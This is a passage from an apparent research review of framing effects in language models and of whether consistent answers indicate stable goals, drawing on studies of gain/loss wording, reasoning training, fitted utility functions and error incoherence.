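Style is evidence about who wrote a page, so one could object that the model has done nothing wrong. People draw similar inferences from a speaker's choice of frame. Dragonevskiy accepts this, but replies that a user's style is not evidence about which river is longer, because the same user could have asked the question formally or casually. The model's 80 percent is a bad answer to that question, even though it is a good prediction of what the page's author would write next.

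Developers can train for the second question after the model has learned to predict text. If they reward true answers in both styles, the model does best by working out which author is right and giving that author's answer each time. The theorem doesn't apply to that kind of training. But the effect could survive where the training doesn't reach, such as in styles developers left out or on questions whose answers they can't check. It could also survive where the model has no idea which author is right, because style is then its only clue.

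Dragonevskiy tested four models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, all of which had had such later training. They were nearly coherent within one question format, with a median guaranteed profit of at most 2.4 cents per ticket traded. But when a trader could bet on an English true-or-false question against the same question in Russian with a yes-or-no answer, the average profit was between 2.1 and 15.1 cents. The largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but on mountain heights and river lengths the median profit from negations and rewordings was 43 and 48 cents, close to the maximum of 50.

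This pattern fits the theorem, since the model seems to have been unsure of those heights and lengths. But Dragonevskiy noticed it only after the planned test had found little incoherence, and changing the language and answer format alters a question more than rewording a sentence does. The 7-billion-parameter model was also nearly certain of most of its answers, so some of its apparent coherence may reflect misplaced confidence.

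### Training against a trader

Dragonevskiy proposes to add the missing comparison to training. The model tries to minimise this total:

task loss + λ · (trader's guaranteed profit) + μ · (p − t)²

The first term measures the model's errors on ordinary questions. The second penalises it for prices that a trader could exploit, including different prices for two wordings. In the third, p is the probability the model gives to a statement with a known answer, and t is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The constants λ and μ weight the last two terms.

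The third term was essential. Without it, about half the training runs produced models that were consistent in a useless way. Some gave everything a probability of about 0.5, while others became confident in beliefs that agreed with each other but not with the facts. With all three terms, ten runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model reduced the average profit across formats to 4.1 cents, compared with 11.6 cents after ordinary training on the same questions. Accuracy on new facts was about the same, at 84.8 and 83.2 percent. Training without the trader left the profit at 13.7 cents, so the improvement came from the penalty for exploitable prices.

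In these runs, Dragonevskiy used a formula to find the trader's best bets. He also trained a small network to pick them out from decoys that offered no guaranteed profit. The network learned to put 75 percent of its budget on the real opportunities, and the model trained against it became about as coherent as with the formula. The method was less stable on the 7-billion-parameter model, where one of four runs collapsed, although a few later runs with other values of λ and μ did not.

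Making answers consistent also doesn't make them correct. When Dragonevskiy adjusted an untrained model's answers until they agreed across different wordings, accuracy on those questions fell from 50.0 to 46.8 percent. Someone who believes the earth is flat would lose nothing to this trader if all their beliefs were consistent. The test statements all came from templates, so it is unclear whether the method would work on ordinary writing.

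### Invariance where checking is cheap

A capable agent could still meet a more modest requirement, which is to make the same choice wherever it can detect the equivalence cheaply. Let B be the most that the agent should spend on checking, given what is at stake. Then:

if M(d) = M(d∗), and the agent can establish this at a cost below B, then C(d) = C(d∗).

This supplies the distinction missing from Blume and colleagues' model. The accountant who can't subtract 10 from 100 violates the requirement, but the one who can't handle 100 facts does not. Because B rises with the stakes, an agent choosing between treatments for 600 people should check more carefully than one buying a bus ticket.

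The agent will usually see only one of the two descriptions, so it can't compare them. It has to recode each description it receives into a standard form, as Tversky and Kahneman suggested. When outcomes are described as survivors or deaths, this takes one subtraction per option and works for every rewording of that kind, including new ones. But no standard form that the agent can compute will cover every equivalent way of writing a program.

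A dealer could exploit the remaining gap by rewriting a simple insurance policy one small step at a time until nobody else would recognise it. The dealer knows that the policy is still the same, but the customer has to work out how to turn it back into the original. Gustafsson would not count the resulting loss as irrational, because it depends on information that the customer lacks. The customer can refuse to buy anything it can't put into standard form, or ask the dealer to show the steps, since checking each step is much easier than finding it.

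The disease problem doesn't need these precautions, because a language model that can subtract 400 from 600 has enough computing power to recognise that the two wordings are equivalent. If its choice reverses between them, a lack of computing power isn't the reason.

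## Do framing effects shrink as language models improve?

In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, showed a framing effect on classic problems from psychology. Two 2026 studies seem to conflict on whether the far more capable models that replaced it also show one. Ge and colleagues found that models trained to reason were insensitive to whether options were worded as gains or losses. Zhang and colleagues found that one of those models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed its advice with the wording about a third of the time.

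### Models that answer at once

Some of the largest effects appear in models that answer without reasoning first. Chandramouli and Gernand collected 11,519 choices from six such models in November 2026. One of the six, Gemini 2.5 Flash, can reason before answering, so they turned that setting off.

The scenarios concerned 600 people in a disease outbreak, a $600,000 reserve fund, 600 pieces of equipment in a storm and 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option kept a third for certain, and the risky option kept either everything or nothing. Each scenario had a gain wording and a loss wording. In the outbreak, for example, the safe option was "200 people are saved for certain" in one version and "400 people will die for certain" in the other. In the outbreak and the storm, the risky option had a one in three chance of keeping everything, so the two options were equally good on average.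 The other two scenarios gave this chance only as a range, from 10 to 50 percent.

The table shows how much less often (in percentage points) each model took the safe option under loss wording, for each number of cards of further information it could read first.

| | No cards | Two cards | Three cards | Four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
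| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Most of the variation came from the loss wording. Without cards, the models took the safe option in 83 to 100 percent of runs under gain wording, but in 5 to 70 percent under loss wording.

The framing effect did not shrink steadily as the models read more cards. GPT-4o-mini's gap nearly doubled between two cards and four, and Qwen3's grew from 2 points to 10. The prompt format was the same for two, three and four cards, so it can't explain this growth. Before most of the runs, Chandramouli and Gernand decided to call a gap small only if its whole 95 percent confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Only two of the 18 results with cards met that standard.

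Once GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read cards, they reacted mainly to one sentence. Both took the safe option at least 96.7 percent of the time in every other scenario, but only 73 and 66 percent of the time when the outbreak scenario mentioned 400 deaths. That scenario closely resembles the famous disease problem, which the models may have seen in training, though the mention of death might also explain the drop. The two outbreak versions may not be perfectly equivalent, because the gain version doesn't state what happens to the other 400 people.

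When there were no cards, paraphrasing a scenario without changing its frame also moved the gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A test that uses one phrasing could therefore rank models in an order that another phrasing would reverse. Newer models weren't reliably less affected by framing. GPT-4.1 came out after GPT-4o, but its gap without cards was about 20 points wider, whether or not the paraphrases were included.

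### Models trained to reason

Ge and colleagues compared conversational models, which answer directly, with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length first. They tested 20 models and 360 people in the United States on three pairs of gambles:

- a 33 percent chance of 100, or a 34 percent chance of 96
- an 80 percent chance of 5,000, or 3,500 for certain
- a 10 percent chance of 7, or a 20 percent chance of 4

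For the loss version, they put the word "lose" in front of each amount. They also varied the order of the options and the kind of explanation requested, and sometimes replaced the probabilities with a list of past payoffs, which made 324 questions in all. Their benchmark was an imaginary agent that always takes the option with the highest expected payoff.

The leading commercial models fell into two groups. The choices of the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of between 0.86 and 1 with the benchmark's. The correlations were below 0.5 for the conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.14 for people. The order of the options and the gain or loss wording both strongly affected the conversational models but barely affected the reasoning models.

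The result for wording depends on how Ge and colleagues measured it. Let p(gain) be how often a model picks an option when the amounts are winnings, and p(loss) how often it picks the matching option when they are losses. Then:

frame consistency = 1 − the average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

The benchmark agent scores 1. In the second pair, for example, the gamble is worth 4,000 on average, so the agent takes the gamble when the outcomes are gains and avoids it when they are losses. The next table applies the formula to this pair for three other imaginary agents.

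| Agent | Takes the gamble to win | Takes the gamble when losing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected payoff | always | never | 1 |
| Always takes the certain amount | never | never | 0 |
| Takes the certain gain but gambles on losses | never | always | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | half the time | half the time | 1 |

An agent that always takes the certain amount gets the worst possible score, although its choices don't contradict each other. Winning 5,000 and losing 5,000 are different outcomes, and an agent may reasonably be cautious about both. An agent that takes the certain gain but gambles on losses gets a perfect score, although this pattern makes people reverse their choice in the disease problem.

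Ge and colleagues were surprised that gain and loss framing seemed to influence people considerably less than it influenced conversational models. Their formula may partly explain this, because it gives an even split of choices the same score as perfect consistency. They pooled the choices of all 360 people, and those choices were much more evenly divided than the models' were.

Reasoning models closely match the benchmark, and this is the more convincing evidence that they would resist rewording, since equivalent descriptions can't sway an agent that maximises expected payoff. They would therefore probably pass a strict test on gambles like these, but Ge and colleagues didn't run one.

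### What reasoning training changes

Commercial models differ in too many ways to show what separates conversational models from reasoning models, so Ge and colleagues also compared open models that come in both forms. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, and a version of the same size trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. The two forms of Qwen3-30B and of Olmo-3-7B differed in the same way. Training in mathematical reasoning is the most obvious difference within each pair.

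Model size seemed to matter less. Larger models tended to come closer to the benchmark, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B came closer than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial conversational model.

The Olmo models also have published checkpoints from each stage of their later training. The conversational and reasoning models already differed after the first stage, in which a model learns from example answers. The later stages of preference training and reinforcement learning made no systematic difference. The conversational model had started from a checkpoint of the reasoning model, so training on conversational examples may have weakened a habit the model already had. If so, a developer could lose this kind of consistency while improving something else.

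The habit also seems to depend on having the probabilities stated. When Ge and colleagues gave a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to the benchmark, but most of the smaller reasoning models moved well away from it. Some movement is reasonable, because a list of 20 payoffs only approximates the original probabilities.

### The same kind of model giving advice

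Zhang and colleagues also used equivalent descriptions, but asked for advice instead of a choice between gambles. They wrote 240 scenarios and presented each with four chances of success (20, 40, 60 and 80 percent) and in three frames (gain, loss and neutral), which made 2,880 prompts. In one scenario, the user is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60 percent chance that this "will lead to a positive financial outcome", and the loss version gives a 40 percent chance that it will not. The model had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

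| | Recommendation changed between gain and loss wording | Switched between yes and no |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, changed their recommendations slightly more often than GPT-4.1-mini, a small conversational model.

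In 92 percent of the 2,153 altered recommendations, the loss wording made the model's answer one step more discouraging. Of these, 1,301 went from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". Readers could also notice the difference. Three people rated 140 pairs of answers for how risky they made the action sound, without knowing which wording had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers to gain wording averaged 3.24 and answers to loss wording averaged 3.51.

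The models' risk ratings also rose under loss wording, by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20 percent but by only 0.11 when it was 80 percent. An evaluator who tested only ventures likely to succeed would therefore underestimate the effect.

Information leakage could justify a model's sensitivity to framing. A user who writes that a plan has a 40 percent chance of not working may be hinting at doubts, and a good adviser might respond to the hint. But the prompt already states the odds exactly, so the user's doubts would have to matter a lot to justify a different answer.

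### Why the two results may not conflict

Both studies included Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the questions probably explain the different results. Reasoning models may be able to avoid framing effects through calculation only when the prompt contains all the information they need, but neither study tested this.

Ge and colleagues' gambles state every payoff and probability, and multiplying them gives a winner. The startup prompt gives a probability but no payoffs. Suppose success would bring a profit of b, failure would cost c, and the chance of success is p. Investing has a positive expected payoff when:

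p > c / (b + c)

If the user stands to gain or lose $8,000, the startup is worth backing when its chance of success is above 50 percent. If the possible profit is $24,000 instead, a chance above 25 percent is enough. The prompt doesn't give the profit or how much risk the user can tolerate, so the model has to choose its own threshold. Longer reasoning can't recover the missing information, and the wording may influence the model's guess. If a model recommended investing above 55 percent after gain wording but above 65 percent after loss wording, its advice at 60 percent would depend on the wording even if its arithmetic were correct.

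Two other studies fit this interpretation. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on questions such as which of two surgeons to choose, one with an 11 percent mortality rate and the other with an 83 percent success rate. The surgeons have different success rates, and subtracting 11 from 100 shows that the first is better, at 89 percent. The table shows the percentage of answers that avoided the framing error, for ordinary Qwen models and for versions that DeepSeek trained on worked reasoning.

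| Parameters | Ordinary Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-R1 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.2% | 35.5% |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | 68.6% |
| 14 billion | 36.5% | 82.6% |
| 32 billion | 60.2% | 86.5% |

The reasoning version did much better at every size. OpenAI's o4-mini, also a reasoning model, scored highest of all 45 models, at 94.1 percent. Knipper and colleagues found no comparable benefit from reasoning for the other seven biases they tested, such as judging people by stereotypes.

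The other study separates beliefs from preferences. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several generations of models ten questions about beliefs, which have correct answers, and six about preferences, such as whether to accept a gamble. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro got two of the belief questions right, and the later Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. But on the preference questions, newer and larger models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six, and Claude 3 Opus to four. Bini and colleagues guess that training on human feedback teaches models human preferences, while more data and computing power help them find correct answers. All these models are now several generations old, so the results show only that answers to the two kinds of question once moved in opposite directions.

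### When the calculation ends in a tie

*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) complicates this interpretation. Payne gave five models stories with three options of equal expected value. In a border dispute, for example, a country could negotiate for a guaranteed half point of territory, match its opponent for a 50 percent chance of one point, or escalate for a 25 percent chance of two. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 calculated the expected values correctly in about 85 percent of the military cases, but still took more risks on average when the story was about losses. Across all the stories, the models that reasoned at length were no less affected by the framing than the others.

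The options tied in o3's calculation, so it turned to other considerations, such as deterrence and the danger of escalation, which depend on the story. To resist framing, a reasoning model may therefore need numbers that are complete and also favour one option, as they do in all three of Ge and colleagues' pairs. In the disease problem the two programmes tie, so a reasoning model could do the arithmetic perfectly and still be swayed by the word "die".

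Payne's loss stories also change the facts. In the gain version of a sports story, the score is tied with two minutes left. In the loss version, the coach's team is 15 points behind. The models chose the riskiest tactic in 0.8 percent of gain versions and 85.6 percent of loss versions. A coach who is far behind has good reason to take risks, so even a description-invariant agent might have answered this way. In a story about changing careers, the models were more cautious in the loss version.

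When Payne replaced the stories with mathematical symbols, GPT-4o and o3 always judged the options equal, and they showed no framing effect even when he forced them to pick one. In the answers he prints, o3 weighs each gain or loss in strict proportion to its size. That leaves little for a frame to influence, whereas the stories left open how much each outcome should count.

A direct test of the interpretation would put strictly equivalent gain and loss wordings to one model, with its reasoning switched on and off, in four versions of the same problem:

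1. The prompt gives the chance of success but no payoffs.
2. It adds payoffs that make one option clearly better.
3. It adds payoffs that make the options equally good on average.
4. It gives no payoffs, but states the lowest chance of success the user would accept.

If the interpretation is right, reasoning should nearly eliminate the framing gap in the second and fourth versions but change it much less in the first and third. If the gap stayed wide in the fourth version, the missing threshold wouldn't be the cause.

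The experimenter would also have to keep the answer format the same. Zhang and colleagues asked for a structured answer with the recommendation field first and the reasoning field last. In *More or Less Wrong* (2025), words such as "more" and "less" in a question biased models' comparisons of two quantities. Asking models to think step by step in ordinary prose greatly reduced these errors, but the benefit was less reliable when the reasoning had to fit a structured format. The format alone may explain some of the difference between Ge and colleagues' results and Zhang and colleagues'.

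### Restating the odds in one form

If a model doesn't put a description into a standard form itself, software can do it first. Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 32 of their scenarios, rewritten to sound more like ordinary conversation. They replaced the sentence about the odds in each prompt with one that gave both figures, such as a 60 percent probability that the plan would lead to a positive outcome and a 40 percent probability that it would not. The share of recommendations that changed between frames fell from 34.2 to 6.7 percent.

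The gain and loss prompts became identical after this step, so no framing effect could remain. The remaining 6.7 percent is about what chance would produce, since two answers to the same conversational prompt disagreed 7.1 percent of the time. The result confirms that the sentence about the odds caused the original changes, but it doesn't show that the models became less sensitive to wording.

Their other remedy was to instruct the model to identify the probabilities of success and failure and to base its advice on those rather than on positive or negative phrasing. Recommendations still changed in 22.8 percent of cases, so the instruction removed only about a third of the changes.

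Rewriting prompts automatically is easy when every prompt states one probability in a fixed place, but harder when a user writes that "most people who try this regret it", because the software first has to work out which outcome the user means and how likely it is. The cards in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment were a looser way of presenting both wordings. One card described what would be kept under each option, and another described what would be lost. Seeing both wordings may have contributed to the smaller gaps for models that opened both cards, although most of the cards also gave reasons to avoid the gamble.

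Zhang and colleagues point out that most of their scenarios have no correct answer because the scenarios include too little information about what the user wants. Putting the odds in a standard form stops the advice from depending on how the user phrased them, but the model still has to choose an acceptable level of risk.

### Size, newer models and context

Framing generally affects larger models less, but the improvement is uneven. In Knipper and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5 avoided the framing error in 36.5 percent of answers at 14 billion parameters, 60.2 percent at 32 billion and 55.8 percent at 72 billion. *DeFrame* (2026), a study of social bias, likewise found that switching between positive and negative wording usually affected larger models less.

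*FramingQA* (2026) found more discouraging results in nine models with up to 70 billion parameters, which answered questions on law, medicine, finance and robotics. Some had good average accuracy but almost never answered a question correctly every way it was asked. The questions had assumptions built into them, some of them false, so the changes in the answers show that the models accepted those assumptions. A model could make this mistake and still treat equivalent descriptions alike.

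*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, September 2026) provides the broadest evidence against steady improvement. It tested 12 models on choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Each prompt first gave some context, such as that the buyer was treating themselves after earning a small reward, or was making an ordinary, practical purchase. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the context suggested pleasure rather than practicality.

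Neither greater size nor reasoning reliably reduced this effect. The largest of three Gemma models was about three times as sensitive as the smallest, while the two larger Qwen3 models were less sensitive than the two smaller ones. Turning on reasoning didn't reduce the effect in any of the four Qwen3 models and significantly increased it in two. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which reasoned before answering, were more sensitive than the largest Qwen3 model.

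These contexts are not equivalent descriptions, because somebody who wants a treat probably does want the nicer jam. A description-invariant shopping assistant could therefore have made the same choices. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models may be inferring the buyer's wishes from the context, and that this may be why the strongest models were the most sensitive to it. If so, a model could respond more to context and less to mere rewording as it improves.

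The context closest to a pure change of frame was payment by gift card rather than from a bank account, since the buyer kept any unspent money in both cases. It had the smallest effect of the five kinds of context, but still raised the share of expensive choices by 36 percent. Across all the contexts, the effect was strongest when a model was nearly undecided without any context. That fits Payne's results, in which the story swayed models that had been indifferent between the options.

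Wording can also affect the probabilities a model assigns to options without changing its choice. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes tests of a decision model called Jev, which returns a probability for each option as well as a choice. In a standard framing problem, Jev chose the certain option in all 500 gain versions and in 485 of 500 loss versions. In an edited version of the problem, it chose the certain option every time, even though the loss wording lowered the probability it gave to the risky option by an average of 10.7 percentage points, the opposite of the usual human pattern. A shift of that size could change the choice if the options were more evenly matched.

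None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. The most recent well-known general models that researchers have tested on equivalent gain and loss wordings are from the generation of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. A literature search found no such test of GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, though their developers may have run some privately. Chandramouli and Gernand have published their scenarios, prompts and code, so anyone with access to the newer models could repeat the experiment with reasoning switched on.

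## Do consistent answers show stable goals?

If repeating these tests on GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5 showed no framing gap, that would be evidence that the models answer equivalent questions the same way, but not that they want anything. In debates about coherent AI, people often infer from consistent answers that a model's preferences fit a single utility function, and from that that the model wants something.

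### Three properties that can come apart

A system can be description-invariant without having goals. A pocket calculator, for example, is invariant within arithmetic: it shows 12 whether someone enters 3 × 4, 4 × 3 or 24 ÷ 2. An agent can also be invariant without having preferences that fit a utility function. Someone may prefer mushrooms to olives, olives to peppers, and peppers to mushrooms however the menu describes them, and no assignment of utilities fits that cycle.

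Preferences can also fit a utility function without being invariant. The agent that valued saving n lives at √n and losing m lives at −√m maximised a utility function within each frame, yet it chose the certain programme when outcomes were described as lives saved and the gamble when they were described as lives lost.

It is harder to say whether a goal-directed agent must be invariant, but the same example suggests that it needs only part of the property. The agent's choice in the disease problem reverses with the frame, but under either wording it prefers 300 survivors to 200 and would work to raise the number, so it has a stable goal of saving lives. A delivery robot, however, has no stable destination if it goes to one building when its instructions say "the town hall" and to another when they say "the mayor's offices", though both phrases refer to the same place.

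A stable goal therefore requires that rewording doesn't change which outcome the agent works towards, though it can change how much risk the agent takes or which route it follows. The argument that incoherence protects people depends on agents behaving like the robot, but most framing experiments measure changes in risk-taking.

### A banana at time 1

Any behaviour fits some utility function if we describe the outcomes finely enough. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences seem to form a cycle. But we could say that it prefers a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. "A banana at time 1" and "a banana at time 2" are now different items, so the cycle disappears.

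Shah's example of a twitching robot relies on the same freedom. But such a function predicts nothing. It assigns no value to an apple at time 4, so nobody could use it to guess the agent's next trade.

The utility function that made the agent with the tickets coherent included time as part of the outcome. We can include wording in the same way, and then no framing effect is inconsistent, however large it is. The claim that capable agents will become description-invariant therefore needs a rule for which differences between outcomes count.

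### Which differences count

The philosopher John Broome discussed this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991), using the example of Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He could deny that this is a cycle, because staying at home looks cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome. If we count the two ways of staying at home separately, his preferences form a line:

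home instead of Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home instead of mountaineering

Maurice's explanation sounds reasonable, but if we accept every explanation like it, transitivity rules out nothing. Broome suggests two possible limits. The first counts outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them, which is close to Gustafsson's rule for money pumps. The second lets people divide outcomes as they like, but requires indifference wherever the difference gives no reason for a preference. Under either limit, somebody has to judge which preferences are reasonable, and a consistency requirement can't provide that judgment.

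*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) replies that decision theory assumes a description containing everything the agent cares about. Choosing that description is a separate task that needs its own theory. On this view, the disease problem shows that people are inconsistent only if we assume they cared about nothing but the numbers of lives and deaths.

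However, caring about the wording can account for the reversal only if the wording changes the value of one option relative to the other. Suppose an agent enjoys reading hopeful sentences, and this adds a value w to both options in the gain frame. It then compares u(sure) + w with u(gamble) + w. The w cancels, so the agent makes the same choice as it would under any other wording. It is hard to see why the options' relative value would change if the agent knows that the wording doesn't affect how many people survive.

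People who rely on an AI agent can also decide for themselves which outcomes count as the same. A hospital that cares only about survival can treat two outcomes as the same whenever the same patients survive. By that rule, a framing effect is a fault in the agent's work for the hospital, even if the agent's choices would be consistent under a finer description of the outcomes.

Experimenters can also avoid the triviality by fixing a list of outcomes in advance, giving each one a single utility, and checking whether these utilities predict choices that they didn't use in the fitting. An agent's preferences can fail this test, so a good fit is informative.

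### Utilities fitted to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short statements, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model two statements at a time and asked which state of the world it preferred. The model could answer only "A" or "B".

Because answers vary between runs, they gave each statement a normal distribution of utility, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then:

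P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has a mean one unit higher than y and both variances are one half, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84 percent.

The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately. Preference cycles were rarer in larger models, falling below 1 percent of sampled triples in the largest. Larger models also valued lotteries at closer to the expected utility of their prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems that emerge with scale.

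Before fitting the utilities, they presented each pair of options in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that always answered "A" counted as indifferent. They have some evidence that this pattern does reflect indifference. GPT-4o chose $10,000 over a car in both orders and chose the car over $1,000, but when the sum was $3,000 it answered "A" in both orders.

But averaging over gain and loss frames in the same way would hide a framing effect. In the disease problem, an average of 47 percent across the two groups chose the certain programme. That looks like near indifference, and a utility function could fit it easily.

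In a separate check on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Mazeika and colleagues translated the statements into six other languages, added typos, changed the option labels and reworded the question. The utilities from the different versions were strongly correlated. Translation comes closest to testing description invariance because it redescribes the outcomes themselves, but the researchers did not compare gain wordings with loss wordings.

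A strong correlation can also hide reversals. Suppose a model rated ten outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 10 in English, but rated the same outcomes 2, 1, 4, 3 and so on in French, swapping each pair of neighbours. The correlation would be about 0.94, even though the model had reversed its preference within all five pairs.

Forcing a model to choose may also make its preferences look more definite than they are. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of choosing. When asked to state their preferences, they gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. "Depends" may indicate incomplete preferences, which a ranking based on forced choices can't show.

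### Rankings that do not affect effort

A model could rank outcomes consistently and still not work harder for the ones it ranks higher. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven newer models. Utilities fitted to some of the models' choices predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the rest, so a utility function described the models' preferences well.

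The models then entered imaginary competitions in which they wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, or translated Chinese into English. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won, and the model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Three judge models compared the entries without seeing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons that had a winner, no better than chance. Even when winning would save 1,000 lives, the models' work was no better than in a competition with no stated outcome.

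The models could write better when the prompt urged them to make an effort, and those entries won 76.8 percent of comparisons with entries written without this encouragement. Outcomes could also affect quality, since entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with entries that had no cause attached. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so that result may reflect the training rather than the models' own rankings.

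Equal effort doesn't prove that a model has no goals. A conscientious translator works equally hard for every client, and the models may not have believed that the sponsor existed. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and their pattern of refusals. Still, the utilities in the experiment predicted more than nine choices in ten but did not predict how well a model would write to bring about the same outcomes.

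### Seven-step ladders

Ajayi and colleagues asked whether a model's preferences extend to altered versions of the statements. They took statements from the list Mazeika and colleagues used and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing one property at a time. For example, a generator might range from poor to excellent. After human review and an audit by GPT-5.5, they kept 100 seven-step ladders.

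Each model compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. If p₁ to p₇ are the rates at which the seven steps win against one of those statements, a coherent model should satisfy:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

This gives 3,000 curves per model, and the main score is the percentage that never fall. Even a curve that rises overall fails if it dips once, for example from 0.50 to 0.45. The table also shows the percentage of curves with a statistically significant trend.

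| | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Clear trend, reasoning off | Clear trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |

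Reasoning raised the main score of every model except GLM-4.5, and it helped the smallest GPT-5.4 model most. Larger models didn't reliably score higher. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.0 percent without reasoning. This casts doubt on the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that coherent values emerge with scale, though they tested older models and used a different measure.

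When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 percent of the time on average, so the failures don't seem to come from misunderstanding the ladders. The models often failed to apply that order when comparing the steps with something else.

Judging by the right-hand columns, some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may come from models responding less to the differences between steps, rather than ordering them better. In all six models, fewer curves had a clear trend with reasoning on, and the average curve for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, was nearly flat. A flat curve passes the main test because it never falls. A model would have good reason to produce a flat curve if it preferred an end to global poverty to any generator. But a model that always answered "A" would also produce one, because the experimenters presented the options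 in both orders equally often, so every step would win half the time.

A model could pass this test and still be swayed by framing, because each step appears in only one wording. It could also fail while treating equivalent descriptions alike, because the steps describe different outcomes. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to framing might cause some of the dips, but they didn't test this.

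### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested Sohl-Dickstein's idea that more intelligent systems are less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave models the same tasks many times and measured whether the mistakes repeated or varied:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely its answers spread around that average. The table gives four cases in which the correct answer is 10.

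| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 11 or 13, equally often | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| 8 or 12, equally often | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 9 or 11, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The last model has the smallest error, but all of that error is variance. Error-incoherence can therefore rise while a model improves. Hägele and colleagues used versions of the formula suited to multiple-choice questions and programming tasks.

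The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and a family of Qwen3 models on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that led to longer reasoning. Difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because among answers to the same science question, those with longer reasoning had more incoherent errors but were about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

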